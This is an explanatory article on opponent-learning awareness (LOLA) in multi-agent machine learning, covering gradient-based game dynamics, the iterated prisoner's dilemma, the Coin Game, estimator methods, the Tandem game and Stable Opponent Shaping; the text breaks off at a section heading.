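# Opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) and the regress of higher-order learning models

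## Two agents that learn at the same time

Opponent-learning awareness is an approach to machine learning in which an agent accounts for other agents' learning. In this literature, "opponent" means any other agent, whether partner or rival. Most learning algorithms adjust an agent's behaviour as though the other agents' behaviour will stay the same. An opponent-aware algorithm predicts how another agent will adjust next and how its own agent's choices will change that adjustment. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) introduced the first such algorithm, LOLA.

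LOLA assumes that the other agent is a simple learner that doesn't predict how its opponent will learn. When two LOLA agents meet, this assumption is false for both, and it is surprisingly hard to correct.

### Gradient steps and differentiable games

A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation an agent may face, the probability of each action. Its parameters are the numbers that fix those probabilities: five of them in the smallest games below, many thousands in a neural network. A loss is a single number that measures how badly the agent is doing, so the agent tries to make it small. (Much of the literature speaks of rewards to maximise. A loss is a reward with the sign reversed.) The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, lists its slope with respect to each parameter and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A gradient step moves the parameters a little way in the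 opposite direction:

θ ← θ − α∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters and α for the step size. With one agent and one loss, repeating this step usually leads to a local minimum, where no small change to θ lowers the loss.

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, define a differentiable game as a set of n players with parameters θ₁, …, θₙ and losses L₁, …, Lₙ. Each loss is a smooth (twice continuously differentiable) function of all the players' parameters, but player i controls only θᵢ. The definition doesn't require convex losses or parameters that are probabilities, so the players can be neural networks. Generative adversarial networks are one example, in which one network produces fake data and a second is trained to distinguish it from real data.

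A naive learner in such a game treats the other agents as fixed and follows the gradient of its own loss with respect to its own parameters. If every agent does this, their gradients form one vector, the simultaneous gradient ξ = (∇₁L₁, …, ∇ₙLₙ), and the whole system updates by θ ← θ − αξ. This update has the same form as gradient descent for a single agent, but it lacks the same convergence guarantee.

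In the standard counterexample, agent 1 controls a single number x and has loss L₁ = xy, and agent 2 controls a single number y and has loss L₂ = −xy, so whatever one gains the other loses. The slope of L₁ in x is y, and the slope of L₂ in y is −x, so one naive step takes (x, y) to (x − αy, y + αx).

With α = 0.1 and a starting point of (1, 1), agent 1 has a loss of 1 and lowers x to 0.9, which would reduce its loss to 0.9 if y stayed at 1. Agent 2 has a loss of −1 and raises y to 1.1, which would reduce its loss to −1.1 if x stayed at 1. Because both move at once, xy becomes 0.99. Agent 1's loss falls by 0.01 instead of 0.1, and agent 2's loss rises from −1 to −0.99 even though it followed its own gradient exactly.

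The point (0, 0) is the only equilibrium of this game, and the step has also carried the agents away from it: the squared distance went from 2 to 0.81 + 1.21 = 2.02. This happens from every starting point other than the origin itself, because the cross terms cancel when one expands the squares:

(x − αy)² + (y + αx)² = (1 + α²)(x² + y²)

Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + α². At α = 0.1 that is one per cent per step, so after a thousand steps the agents are about 145 times as far away as they started. A smaller α slows the outward spiral but does not stop it. The agents stop drifting outwards only in the limit of infinitesimal steps, and even then they circle the origin for ever. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) shows this by an analogy with physics, in which ½(x² + y²) behaves like the energy of a frictionless system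 and stays constant as the agents move.

The vector field ξ = (y, −x) is not the gradient of any single function. The two agents are therefore not descending a shared loss, and they are not guaranteed to converge.

### What counts as a good place to stop

Game theory's usual answer is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no agent can lower its own loss by changing only its own strategy. Gradient learners have only local information about their losses, so the realistic version for them is a local Nash equilibrium, where no agent can lower its loss by making a small change to its own strategy. The origin of the xy game is one, because agent 1's loss is zero for every x when y = 0, and agent 2's loss is zero for every y when x = 0.

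If we change one sign so that both agents have the loss xy, their interests coincide completely. The origin is still a Nash equilibrium, by the same reasoning, but it is a terrible outcome. If x goes up and y goes down by the same amount t, both losses become −t², which the agents can make as low as they like. The Nash condition requires only that neither agent can improve on the origin by moving alone. Naive learners do well here. Each step multiplies the difference x − y by 1 + α and the sum x + y by 1 − α, so from almost any start they move in a direction that keeps lowering both losses. An algorithm that guaranteed convergence to Nash equilibria would bring them back to the origin, even though they would do better to leave it.

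For this reason Letcher and co-authors prefer to target stable fixed points. A fixed point is a point where ξ = 0, so naive learners stay where they are. It is stable if the Hessian of the game, the matrix H of first derivatives of ξ, is positive semi-definite there, that is, if vᵀHv ≥ 0 for every displacement v. After a small displacement v from the fixed point, a naive step is approximately −αHv, so the condition means that the step does not push the learners further out along v. With a single loss and an invertible H, this is the second-derivative test for a local minimum.

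In the game where both losses are xy, H has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) and eigenvalues 1 and −1. The origin fails the test because the negative eigenvalue corresponds to a direction in which both players can lower their losses by leaving it. In the original xy game, H has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and vᵀHv is exactly zero for every v, so each update is perpendicular to the players' displacement from the origin. The origin passes, but only just, and naive learners with finite steps still spiral away from it. A stable fixed point is therefore a point where an algorithm *ought* to converge, even if naive learning does not.

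A local Nash equilibrium need not be a stable fixed point, or the reverse. In *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) proved that every local Nash equilibrium is a stable fixed point in two-player zero-sum games, but the game with the shared loss xy shows that this does not hold for all games. Letcher and colleagues give an example of a stable fixed point that is not a local Nash equilibrium, with losses L₁ = x³ + xy and L₂ = −xy. The origin is stable, yet agent 1 can lower its loss by ε³ by moving x to −ε. They argue that this gain would not last, and the algebra supports them. Agent 2's next naive step moves y to −αε, which adds αε² to agent 1's loss, more than the gain whenever ε is smaller than α. The argument is persuasive for agents that keep learning, but less so for a player who moves only once.

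Both notions also give no basis for preferring one equilibrium to another, even when one is bad and the other is much better. The iterated prisoner's dilemma, the game used most in research on opponent-aware learning, has equilibria of both kinds.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. In the version that Foerster and colleagues use, mutual cooperation pays −1 to each and mutual defection −2 to each; if only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −3. As losses, with the row agent's loss first:

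| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

Defecting lowers an agent's loss by 1 whatever the other agent does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium in a single round, although both agents would prefer mutual cooperation.

Repetition changes this, because an agent can answer today's defection tomorrow. The iterated game goes on for ever, with a discount factor of 0.96: each round counts for 96 per cent of the round before. Multiplying the discounted total by 1 − 0.96 turns it into an average loss per round, so steady mutual cooperation scores 1 and steady mutual defection 2. (Other papers use other payoffs. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, have rewards of 3 for mutual cooperation and 5 for a lone defector, so scores do not carry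 over from one paper to the next.)

Agents in these experiments usually have memory-one policies, which depend only on the previous round. Such a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, CC, CD, DC and DD (own move first, C for cooperate and D for defect). The learner adjusts five unrestricted real numbers, and the logistic function maps each to a probability between 0 and 1. Given two such policies, one can calculate both expected losses exactly, without simulating play. The iterated game is thus a differentiable game with ten parameters, which is small enough to study closely.

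The best-known memory-one policy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last move. Its five probabilities, in the order above, are 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous with two computer tournaments. He recounts on his *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site* that tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won the first tournament and then a larger one with 62 entries.

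Tit-for-tat is strong because it gives the other agent a reason to cooperate. Against it, an agent that always cooperates has an average loss of 1. An agent that always defects has a loss of 0 in the first round and 2 in every later round, which averages 1.92. Alternating between defection and cooperation averages about 1.47. Cooperation is therefore the best reply, and tit-for-tat risks little because an agent that always defects can exploit it only once.

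Sources differ on whether two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, say they are not, because the best reply to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate. Foerster and colleagues list the pair among the game's infinitely many Nash equilibria. By the definition above they are right, because replying with tit-for-tat gives the same loss of 1 as always cooperating. The two replies lead to different outcomes only after a mistake. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting indefinitely, whereas if one player cooperated unconditionally, both would soon return to cooperating.

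Naive learners mostly miss all this and end in mutual defection. Early in training, both policies are close to random, so neither agent's next move depends much on what the other just did. The table shows that defecting against an opponent that does not react raises an agent's payoff by 1 per round, with no later loss, so each agent's gradient favors defection. Becoming a reciprocator would raise an agent's payoff by changing what the other agent *learns*, but a naive gradient treats that as fixed. Foerster and colleagues reported this outcome in 2017 for agents with exact gradients. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, found it again when they trained two small language models independently, and Lee and colleagues still treat it as the problem to solve in late 2026.

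### Matching pennies and the Coin Game

Two other games recur in the experiments. In matching pennies, each agent shows heads or tails; one wins a point from the other if the coins match, and loses a point if they differ. Each agent can exploit any leaning by the other towards heads or tails, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to play 50/50. A single round is equivalent to the xy game. If x and y measure how far each agent leans towards heads, from −1 to 1, the agent that wants a mismatch has expected loss xy and the other has −xy. The iterated version again uses memory-one policies. Foerster and colleagues set its discount factor to 0.9 because learning was more stable there than at higher values.

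The Coin Game, devised by Lerer and Peysakhovich in 2017, is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which no single action means "cooperate". Two players, one red and one blue, move around a 5×5 grid on which red and blue coins appear. Picking up any coin earns a point, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses two, so the pair loses a point overall. If both players pick up every coin they can reach, as selfishly trained agents did in the 2017 experiments, each can expect a score of about zero.

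The rules have since changed. Lee and colleagues use a 3×3 grid whose edges wrap around, with one coin of each colour always on the board and episodes of 16 steps. In every version, cooperation is a pattern of movement that an agent must learn and also recognise in its opponent. The policies are neural networks, and no formula gives the expected loss, so agents must estimate their gradients from sampled play.

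### Predictions that contain each other

A naive learner computes its step using its opponent's current parameters, but the opponent will have updated them by the time the step takes effect. The natural fix is to predict that update. If agent 2 is a naive learner and agent 1 knows its parameters, loss and step size α, agent 1 can easily calculate the update as −α∇₂L₂. LOLA starts from this prediction and also accounts for how agent 1's own parameters affect it.

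But suppose agent 2 is also predicting how agent 1 will learn. Agent 2's next step is then no longer −α∇₂L₂, because it depends on what agent 2 expects agent 1 to do. To predict that step, agent 1 has to reconstruct agent 2's forecast of agent 1. If that forecast is accurate, it includes agent 1's forecast of agent 2, which is what agent 1 was trying to compute.

Ann can stop the chain by assuming that Bob is naive, or that Bob assumes she is naive, and so on to any depth she can compute. But if Bob stops at the same depth, each of them assumes the other uses one level fewer than they really do, so both are wrong. Foerster and colleagues anticipated this problem and asked whether their method would start an "arms race" of ever higher-order corrections. One could instead look for a pair of learning rules in which each agent is right about the other, much as one solves two equations in two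 unknowns. So far, though, there is no guarantee that such a pair exists, or that ever deeper predictions would converge to it.

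## How LOLA differentiates through another agent's learning step

LOLA cuts the chain of predictions at its first link. Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 is a naive learner, so that agent 2's next step will be

Δθ₂ = −α∇₂L₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here α is the step size that agent 1 assumes agent 2 will use. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher et al., 2022) calls it the look-ahead rate and notes that it may differ from agent 2's real step size. Agent 1's own step size is written β below.

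Instead of its loss at the current parameters, L₁(θ₁, θ₂), a LOLA agent tries to reduce its loss as it will be after the predicted step:

L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

Agent 2 follows the slope of L₂, which depends on both agents' parameters. Agent 1 therefore changes agent 2's learning step, Δθ₂, when it changes θ₁.

### The three terms of the update

If the predicted step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives a good approximation to the new loss:

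L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ L₁ + (∇₂L₁)ᵀΔθ₂

The second part is the change that agent 2's step will make to agent 1's loss. For each of agent 2's parameters, it multiplies the predicted movement by the effect of that movement on L₁, and then it adds up the results. Both factors depend on θ₁, so the product rule yields two terms when agent 1 differentiates, and the full gradient has three:

∇₁L₁ + ∇₁₂L₁Δθ₂ + (∇₁Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂L₁

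- ∇₁L₁ is agent 1's own gradient, the only term that a naive learner uses.
- ∇₁₂L₁Δθ₂ is the response to the predicted step. The matrix ∇₁₂L₁ holds the mixed second derivatives of L₁, which measure how agent 1's own gradient changes as θ₂ moves. This term corrects the own gradient for the move that agent 2 is about to make.
- (∇₁Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂L₁ is the shaping term. It comes from differentiating through agent 2's step.

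Agent 1 multiplies the sum by β and subtracts it from θ₁.

Substituting the naive step into the shaping term gives −α∇₁₂L₂∇₂L₁. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017) explains this product with two agents called Alice and Bob. The factor ∇₂L₁ measures how a change in Bob's policy affects Alice, and ∇₁₂L₂ measures how Alice's policy affects the direction in which Bob learns. Alice uses their product to change her policy so that Bob's learning helps her.

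Naive learners spiral outwards in the game with losses L₁ = xy and L₂ = −xy. With LOLA, agent 1 predicts that y will change by αx, so its loss after that step is x(y + αx) = xy + αx². The slope of this loss in x is y + 2αx, where y comes from agent 1's own gradient and the response and shaping terms contribute αx each. The same calculation for agent 2 gives a slope in y of −x + 2αy.

With α = β = 0.1 and a start at (1, 1), x falls to 0.88 and y rises to 1.08. The squared distance from the equilibrium drops from 2 to about 1.94, whereas a naive step raised it to 2.02. The extra terms pull both parameters toward the equilibrium because each agent expects that moving further from it would lead the other to learn to exploit the move.

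### The missing middle term

Foerster and colleagues left out the middle term. They wanted to influence the opponent's learning, so they treated ∇₂L₁ as a constant when differentiating and left the effect of this choice to future work. Letcher and colleagues restored the term a year later, but the literature has not settled on one version. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) again presents LOLA without it. Two papers that report results for "LOLA" may therefore have used different update rules.

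In the xy game, including the middle term affects only how fast the agents converge. With α = β = 0.1, each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by about 0.990 without the term and about 0.970 with it. Even without the term, the agents' distance from the equilibrium is less than one per cent of its starting value after a thousand steps.

Keeping the middle term but dropping the shaping term gives LookAhead, which Zhang and Lesser proposed in 2010. A LookAhead agent adapts to the step it expects from its opponent but doesn't try to influence that step. Letcher and colleagues argue that this describes a single update more accurately. The agents move at the same moment, so agent 2's next step depends on agent 1's old parameters, and agent 1's change can affect only the step after that. They are right about the timing, but over many updates agent 1 still influences agent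 2, with a delay of one step.

In their experiments on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with α = 1 and losses averaged over 300 runs, LookAhead agents mostly defected. LOLA agents with all three terms mostly played tit-for-tat, and their losses were close to 1. Cooperation therefore comes from the term that differentiates through the opponent's learning step rather than from predicting that step alone.

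### Exact and Taylor LOLA

The three-term formula is Taylor LOLA, because it starts from an approximation. Exact LOLA skips the expansion and differentiates L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) directly. The chain rule then gives two terms:

∇₁L₁ + (∇₁Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂L₁, with both gradients of L₁ taken at (θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

The first term already includes the response to the predicted step, because agent 1 computes its gradient at the point where it expects agent 2 to be. Expanding both terms to first order in α gives the Taylor formula, including its middle term, so the versions differ only by terms of order α² and higher. They agree exactly in the xy game because L₁ is linear in y. They can differ substantially when the loss is curved and the look-ahead rate is as large as 1.

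Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use the exact version. They report that it is easier to implement and generally gives better and more consistent results. (The 2018 paper uses the label "LOLA-Ex" for something else, namely Taylor LOLA with derivatives calculated from formulas instead of estimated from play.)

### Why the shaping term favours tit-for-tat

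In the prisoner's dilemma table, cooperating adds 1 to an agent's own loss and subtracts 2 from the other agent's, whatever the other does. Suppose that Bob cooperates with the same probability y in every round, and that Alice cooperates with probability p if Bob has just cooperated and q if he has just defected. To keep the arithmetic short, let the agents adjust these probabilities directly.

If Bob cooperates, he pays 1 now. He also raises the chance that Alice cooperates in the next round by p − q, and her cooperation is worth 2 to him, discounted by 0.96. The slope of his average loss in y is therefore

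1 − 1.92(p − q)

When Alice ignores what Bob does, p equals q, so the slope is 1 and Bob learns to defect. If p exceeds q by more than about 0.52, the slope becomes negative and Bob learns to cooperate. Alice can reverse Bob's gradient only by making her cooperation depend on his.

Now let all three probabilities start at 0.5. Alice's own gradient is 0.48 for p and 0.48 for q, because cooperating costs her the same in either case. A naive Alice lowers both by equal amounts and opens no gap between them. The shaping term separates them. Raising p by a small amount shifts Bob's predicted step towards cooperation by 1.92α times that amount, and each unit of cooperation by Bob takes 2 off Alice's loss. Raising q has the opposite effect on Bob. With the shaping term added, Alice's slopes are

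0.48 − 3.84α for p, and 0.48 + 3.84α for q

For any look-ahead rate above 0.125, Alice raises p and lowers q, which is a move towards tit-for-tat. (With the middle term included, the threshold is 0.1.) Below that rate she lowers both, though q faster than p. She reciprocates because she does better when Bob learns to cooperate. The calculation gives her no preference for fairness or for Bob's welfare.

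The full game behaves the same way. Zhao and colleagues found that for policies close to random and a large enough look-ahead rate, the LOLA update always moved an agent towards tit-for-tat, that is, towards cooperating if and only if the other agent had just cooperated. They also found that naive learners can reach tit-for-tat if they start sufficiently close to it, but never from policies close to random. This fits the slope of Bob's loss above. Ordinary gradients favour cooperation once the gap between p and q is wide, but the shaping term is needed to open that gap.

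### Estimating the update from play

All of this requires formulas for the expected losses, which games such as the Coin Game lack. Agents can estimate an ordinary gradient from sampled episodes with a standard policy-gradient method. They multiply the loss in each episode by the gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken, then average over many episodes. A step against this gradient makes actions that preceded low losses more likely.

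The shaping term also needs the mixed second derivatives of agent 2's loss. The agents choose their actions independently, so the probability of an episode splits into one factor that depends on θ₁, another that depends on θ₂, and the randomness of the game itself. Foerster and colleagues differentiated once with respect to each agent's parameters and obtained

∇₁₂L₂ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ℓₜ s₁,ₜ s₂,ₜᵀ ]

where γ is the discount factor, ℓₜ is agent 2's loss in round t, and s₁,ₜ and s₂,ₜ are the sums, over all rounds up to t, of the gradients of the log-probabilities of each agent's actions. The formula is correct on average, but a single episode is a very noisy guide to that average. Each of the two sums consists of terms that average to zero, and its spread grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. The spread of the product grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds itself,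 and can easily hide the effect that the agent wants to measure.

Foerster and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging over batches of 4,000 episodes. OpenAI listed the memory and computing power this required among the method's drawbacks.

Deep-learning software computes derivatives automatically, but differentiating the usual policy-gradient objective twice can give the wrong result. The objective treats sampled losses as fixed numbers, which leaves the first derivative correct but can remove terms from the second. *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar et al., 2018) gives a one-parameter example in which the true second derivative is −4 and the usual method yields −2. It corrects this by multiplying each sampled loss by an expression that always equals 1 but whose derivative restores the missing terms, however many times the software differentiates.

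With this tool they built LOLA-DiCE, which simulates the opponent's learning instead of approximating its effect:

1. Sample episodes with the two current policies.
2. Use them to take a simulated gradient step for the opponent, and repeat both operations for as many steps as desired.
3. Sample new episodes against the resulting policy, and differentiate the agent's loss through the whole chain.

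LOLA-DiCE needs no Taylor expansion and can look ahead more than one step. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with only 64 episodes per batch and five runs, LOLA-DiCE agents learned to cooperate, while the original sampled LOLA showed no stable learning. *DiCE* reduced noise by subtracting a baseline, an expected loss, from the observed loss. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) pointed out that this baseline didn't reduce the variance of higher derivatives, and offered an estimator that does.

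### Estimating the other agent's policy

LOLA as described so far has direct access to the opponent's parameters, θ₂. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that infers them. The agent observes the opponent's actions in different situations, finds the parameters that make those actions most probable, and uses these estimates in place of θ₂. It keeps refitting them to recent play because the opponent's parameters change as it learns.

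Five well-estimated probabilities completely describe an opponent with a memory-one policy. When the opponent's policy is a neural network, the agent can't recover the true parameters even from unlimited observation, because many parameter settings produce identical behaviour. For instance, reordering the units within a layer changes the list of parameters but not the policy. The estimated opponent may then act like the real one but learn differently.

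### The 2018 experiments

In the main experiments, Foerster and colleagues trained two agents together with the same algorithm, 50 times for each combination of game and algorithm. The "formula" rows below use derivatives calculated from the expected losses, and the "sampled" rows use derivatives estimated from play. Figures in brackets are standard deviations.

| Both agents | Prisoner's dilemma: probability of tit-for-tat | Prisoner's dilemma: average loss per round | Matching pennies: probability of the Nash strategy | Matching pennies: average loss per round |
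|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, formula | 20.8% | 1.98 (0.14) | 0.0% | 0 (0.37) |
| LOLA, formula | 81.0% | 1.06 (0.19) | 98.8% | 0 (0.02) |
| Naive, sampled | 20.0% | 1.98 (0.00) | 13.2% | 0 (0.19) |
| LOLA, sampled | 66.4% | 1.17 (0.34) | 93.2% | 0 (0.06) |

In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents with formula derivatives had a loss close to 1, the loss for mutual cooperation, while naive learners had a loss close to 2, the loss for mutual defection. The loss is a safer guide than the tit-for-tat column, which gives "the probability of agents playing TFT", not a share of runs. The sampled naive pairs had an average loss of 1.98, with a standard deviation of 0.00. If a fifth of them had ended in mutual cooperation, the average would have been about 1.8 and the loss would have varied between runs.

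In matching pennies, whatever one agent wins the other loses, so the average loss is uninformative and the spread of results is more useful. Naive learners moved towards nearly deterministic strategies, which an opponent can exploit, and their results varied widely, while LOLA agents settled on 50/50. The xy calculation explains this difference, because a single round of matching pennies is the same game.

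Zhao and colleagues replicated the prisoner's dilemma result in 2022 with exact LOLA, tuned step sizes and 20 runs. Every run passed their test for tit-for-tat, which required high average rewards and a probability of cooperation below 0.65 after the other agent had defected. With payoffs equivalent to those in the 2018 experiment, the average LOLA policy cooperated with probability 1.00 in the first round and whenever the other agent had just cooperated, and with probability 0.00 otherwise. Each policy had five adjustable numbers. When the researchers used neural networks instead for the same game, LOLA often failed.

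Foerster and colleagues also entered LOLA in a round-robin tournament against four older learning algorithms: a Q-learner (which learns the long-run value of each action), a variant that learns values for joint actions, policy hill-climbing, and "Win or Learn Fast", which learns faster when it is losing. Each pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma. In matching pennies it finished near the middle, as expected of an agent close to the equilibrium strategy, which breaks even against every opponent. The prisoner's dilemma result is encouraging because none of the four opponents updates exactly as LOLA assumes. But the tournament included only four opponents, and none of them was designed to influence LOLA's learning in return.

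The researchers used the Coin Game to test LOLA with neural networks. Each policy was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, and they ran each condition ten times. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour, while about 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. When LOLA agents used estimated models of their opponents, that share fell to about 60 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent that picking up coins at random would give, and learning was less stable.

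These Coin Game figures are less reliable than the others. Zhao and colleagues found bugs in the original code, including one that awarded every tie to the red agent, and concluded that these bugs make the 2018 results irreproducible. In their corrected game, LOLA-DiCE agents soon learned to always defect. The new experiment also used a different estimator, shorter episodes and a larger network of another type, so it doesn't cleanly refute the original result. Even so, the evidence that LOLA works beyond very small policies was weaker than it looked in 2018.

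### What the method takes for granted

LOLA requires a lot of information about the other agent. An agent can estimate its opponent's policy instead of reading its parameters, but it still needs the opponent's loss function to compute the shaping term. In 2017, OpenAI hoped that later versions would infer the opponent's rewards by observing its learning. In 2024, Qiao and colleagues still assumed full access to the opponent's learning algorithm, rewards and gradients.

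The agent must also supply a look-ahead rate, which in principle should match the opponent's actual learning rate. Researchers have instead used it to control how strongly the agent shapes its opponent. Zhao and colleagues raised and lowered it until their results stopped improving, and the LOLA-DiCE experiments set it to 1 although the agents' real learning rate was 0.3. The example of Alice and Bob shows why the true rate may not work well. If Bob learns at a rate below 0.125, an Alice who models him correctly begins by cooperating less in every situation.

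LOLA-DiCE removed the limit of looking ahead only one learning step, though each additional step requires more episodes and memory. It still assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, no matter how many steps it simulates, and even when it estimates the opponent's policy.

Later researchers found two ways to replace LOLA's model of how the opponent learns. Willi and colleagues looked for pairs of update rules under which each agent correctly predicts the other's update. In 2022, Lu and colleagues introduced Model-Free Opponent Shaping, which makes no assumption about how the opponent learns and needs only first derivatives.

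## Why two LOLA agents push each other away from equilibrium

In the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, two LOLA agents did well even though each wrongly assumed the other was a naive learner. But Letcher and colleagues built a small game in which LOLA leaves both agents worse off than naive learning does.

### The Tandem game

Two riders share a tandem but face in opposite directions. Rider 1 pedals with force x and rider 2 with force y, and a negative number means pedalling backwards. To move together they need x and y to roughly cancel, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their losses are

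L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

Each agent's own gradient is 2(x + y − 1), which is zero wherever x + y = 1, so the fixed points form a line. Every entry of the Hessian is 2, so vᵀHv = 2(v₁ + v₂)², which is never negative. Every point on the line is therefore stable.

It helps to write s for the sum x + y and d for the difference x − y. The losses become s² − s − d for agent 1 and s² − s + d for agent 2. Two agents that use the same algorithm always have equal gradients here, so x and y move by equal amounts and d never changes. Only the shared part, s² − s, depends on how they learn, and it is also their average loss. Naive learners with a small step size end at s = 1, where it is 0. (Both would do better at s = ½, where it is −¼, but from there each gains by pedalling a little harder.)

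A LOLA agent 1 predicts that y will change by −2α(s − 1). The three terms of its update are then

- 2(s − 1), its own gradient
- −4α(s − 1), the response to the predicted step
- −4αs, the shaping term

On the line s = 1, the first two terms are zero and the shaping term is −4α for both agents. Letcher and colleagues factor out the −α and write the pair of shaping terms as (4, 4). If the look-ahead rate and step size are both 0.1, each agent raises its parameter by 0.04, and s goes from 1 to 1.08. LOLA therefore leaves every stable fixed point of the game.

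The three terms add up to zero, and the agents come to rest, where

x + y = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α)

At α = 0.1 this is 1.333, and the average loss is 1.333 × 0.333 = 4/9. Since d has not changed, each agent's loss is 4/9 higher than if both had been naive learners starting from the same point.

A smaller α brings the resting point closer to the line (s = 1.02 at α = 0.01) but weakens the shaping that LOLA is designed to provide. The resting sum exceeds 1 only for positive α below ¼, although Letcher and colleagues state that it does so for every positive α. At higher rates, the agents do not settle from almost any starting point, and both losses grow without limit.

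### Each agent expects the other to yield

A naive partner would respond to harder pedalling by easing off. If agent 1 raises x by a small amount, it expects agent 2's next step to be lower by 2α times that amount, and each unit taken off y lowers L₁ by about 2s. Pushing therefore looks worthwhile to agent 1 and, by symmetry, to agent 2. At the resting point for α = 0.1, each predicts that the other will ease off by 0.067 at the next step. Neither eases off, and both repeat the same wrong prediction. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

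The push benefits a LOLA agent when its partner really is naive. If agent 1 uses LOLA and agent 2 is naive, with all rates at 0.1, x + y settles at 1.125. From then on, x rises and y falls by 0.025 at every step, so agent 1's loss falls and agent 2's rises indefinitely. When both agents use LOLA, the same behaviour leaves each with a loss of 4/9.

LOLA agents do not push each other away from equilibrium in every game. The shaping term, −α∇₁₂L₂∇₂L₁, vanishes at a fixed point if ∇₂L₁ = 0, meaning that agent 1 has nothing to gain from a small change in agent 2's parameters. This condition always holds when the losses sum to zero or are identical, because ∇₂L₂ = 0 then implies ∇₂L₁ = 0. Letcher (2018), in *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games*, the master's thesis behind the paper, proves that LOLA converges locally to stable fixed points in two-player zero-sum games and in fully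 cooperative ones, provided that α is small enough and the Hessian is invertible. In the Tandem game, by contrast, agent 2 cannot reduce its own loss by changing y at any point on the line, but a lower y would reduce agent 1's loss.

Leaving a fixed point can help both agents. The thesis adds a term to each loss of the xy game, giving L₁ = xy − y and L₂ = −xy + x. The origin is still a stable fixed point, where both losses are 0. LOLA agents with α = 0.1 leave it and settle near (−0.077, 0.115), where their losses are about −0.12 and −0.07. Each agent has moved its parameter in the direction that lowers the other's loss. An algorithm that always returned to stable fixed points would miss this gain, so that property, which LOLA lacks, is desirable in the Tandem game but not in every game.

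### Mixing LOLA with LookAhead

LookAhead is LOLA without the shaping term. In the Tandem game its gradient is 2(1 − 2α)(s − 1), which is zero exactly on the line. In general, the LookAhead gradients of all the agents form the vector

ξ₀ = (I − αHₒ)ξ

where ξ is the simultaneous gradient, I the identity matrix, and Hₒ the Hessian with each agent's second derivatives in its own parameters set to zero. Wherever ξ is zero, ξ₀ is zero too, so LookAhead keeps every fixed point. Zhang and Lesser had proved in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction* (2010) that such agents reach a Nash equilibrium in a restricted class of games. But the shaping term, which makes LOLA leave fixed points, is also the one that produces tit-for-tat.

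Letcher and colleagues therefore proposed Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), which keeps the shaping term but gives it a variable weight p between 0 and 1. If S is the vector of all the agents' shaping terms, the combined gradient is

ξₚ = ξ₀ + pS

Setting p = 0 gives LookAhead, and setting p = 1 gives LOLA. No constant p between 0 and 1 solves the problem. With p = ½ and α = 0.1, for instance, agents in the Tandem game still overshoot to s = 1.14. SOS instead recalculates p at every step, using two rules.

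**The direction rule** keeps the update from working against LookAhead. It uses the inner product ⟨S, ξ₀⟩, which is negative when the two vectors point in broadly opposite directions. If it is zero or positive, the rule allows full shaping, p₁ = 1. Otherwise

p₁ = min{1, a‖ξ₀‖² / |⟨S, ξ₀⟩|}

where a is a constant between 0 and 1. The inner product of ξₚ and ξ₀ is then at least (1 − a)‖ξ₀‖², so shaping can slow LookAhead's progress but never cancel or reverse it.

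**The small-gradient rule** turns shaping off near fixed points. When the length of ξ is below a second constant b, also between 0 and 1, it sets p₂ = ‖ξ‖². Otherwise p₂ = 1. (Squaring the length makes p₂ differentiable at the fixed point, which the proofs need.)

SOS uses the smaller of p₁ and p₂. Suppose two agents start at LOLA's resting point x = y = 0.667, with α = 0.1 and a = b = 0.5. Each entry of ξ₀ is 0.533 and each entry of S is −0.533, so the two terms cancel and LOLA agents stay there. The direction rule sets p to 0.5, which leaves each agent a gradient of 0.267, so x and y both fall towards the line. The small-gradient rule alone would not have moved them, because ‖ξ‖ is 0.94 at that point, well above b. The small-gradient rule is needed when the agents approach the line from below. LookAhead and the shaping term then both increase x and y, so the direction rule alone would allow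 full shaping all the way to the line, and the agents would overshoot it.

Both rules use the gradients of all the agents together, which seems odd when each agent is minimising its own loss. Letcher's thesis describes a version in which each agent sets its own p from its own part of ξ, ξ₀ and S, and argues that the same guarantees hold. SOS needs only a little more computation than LOLA, taking about 12 per cent longer in the thesis's prisoner's dilemma experiment.

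### What Letcher and colleagues proved

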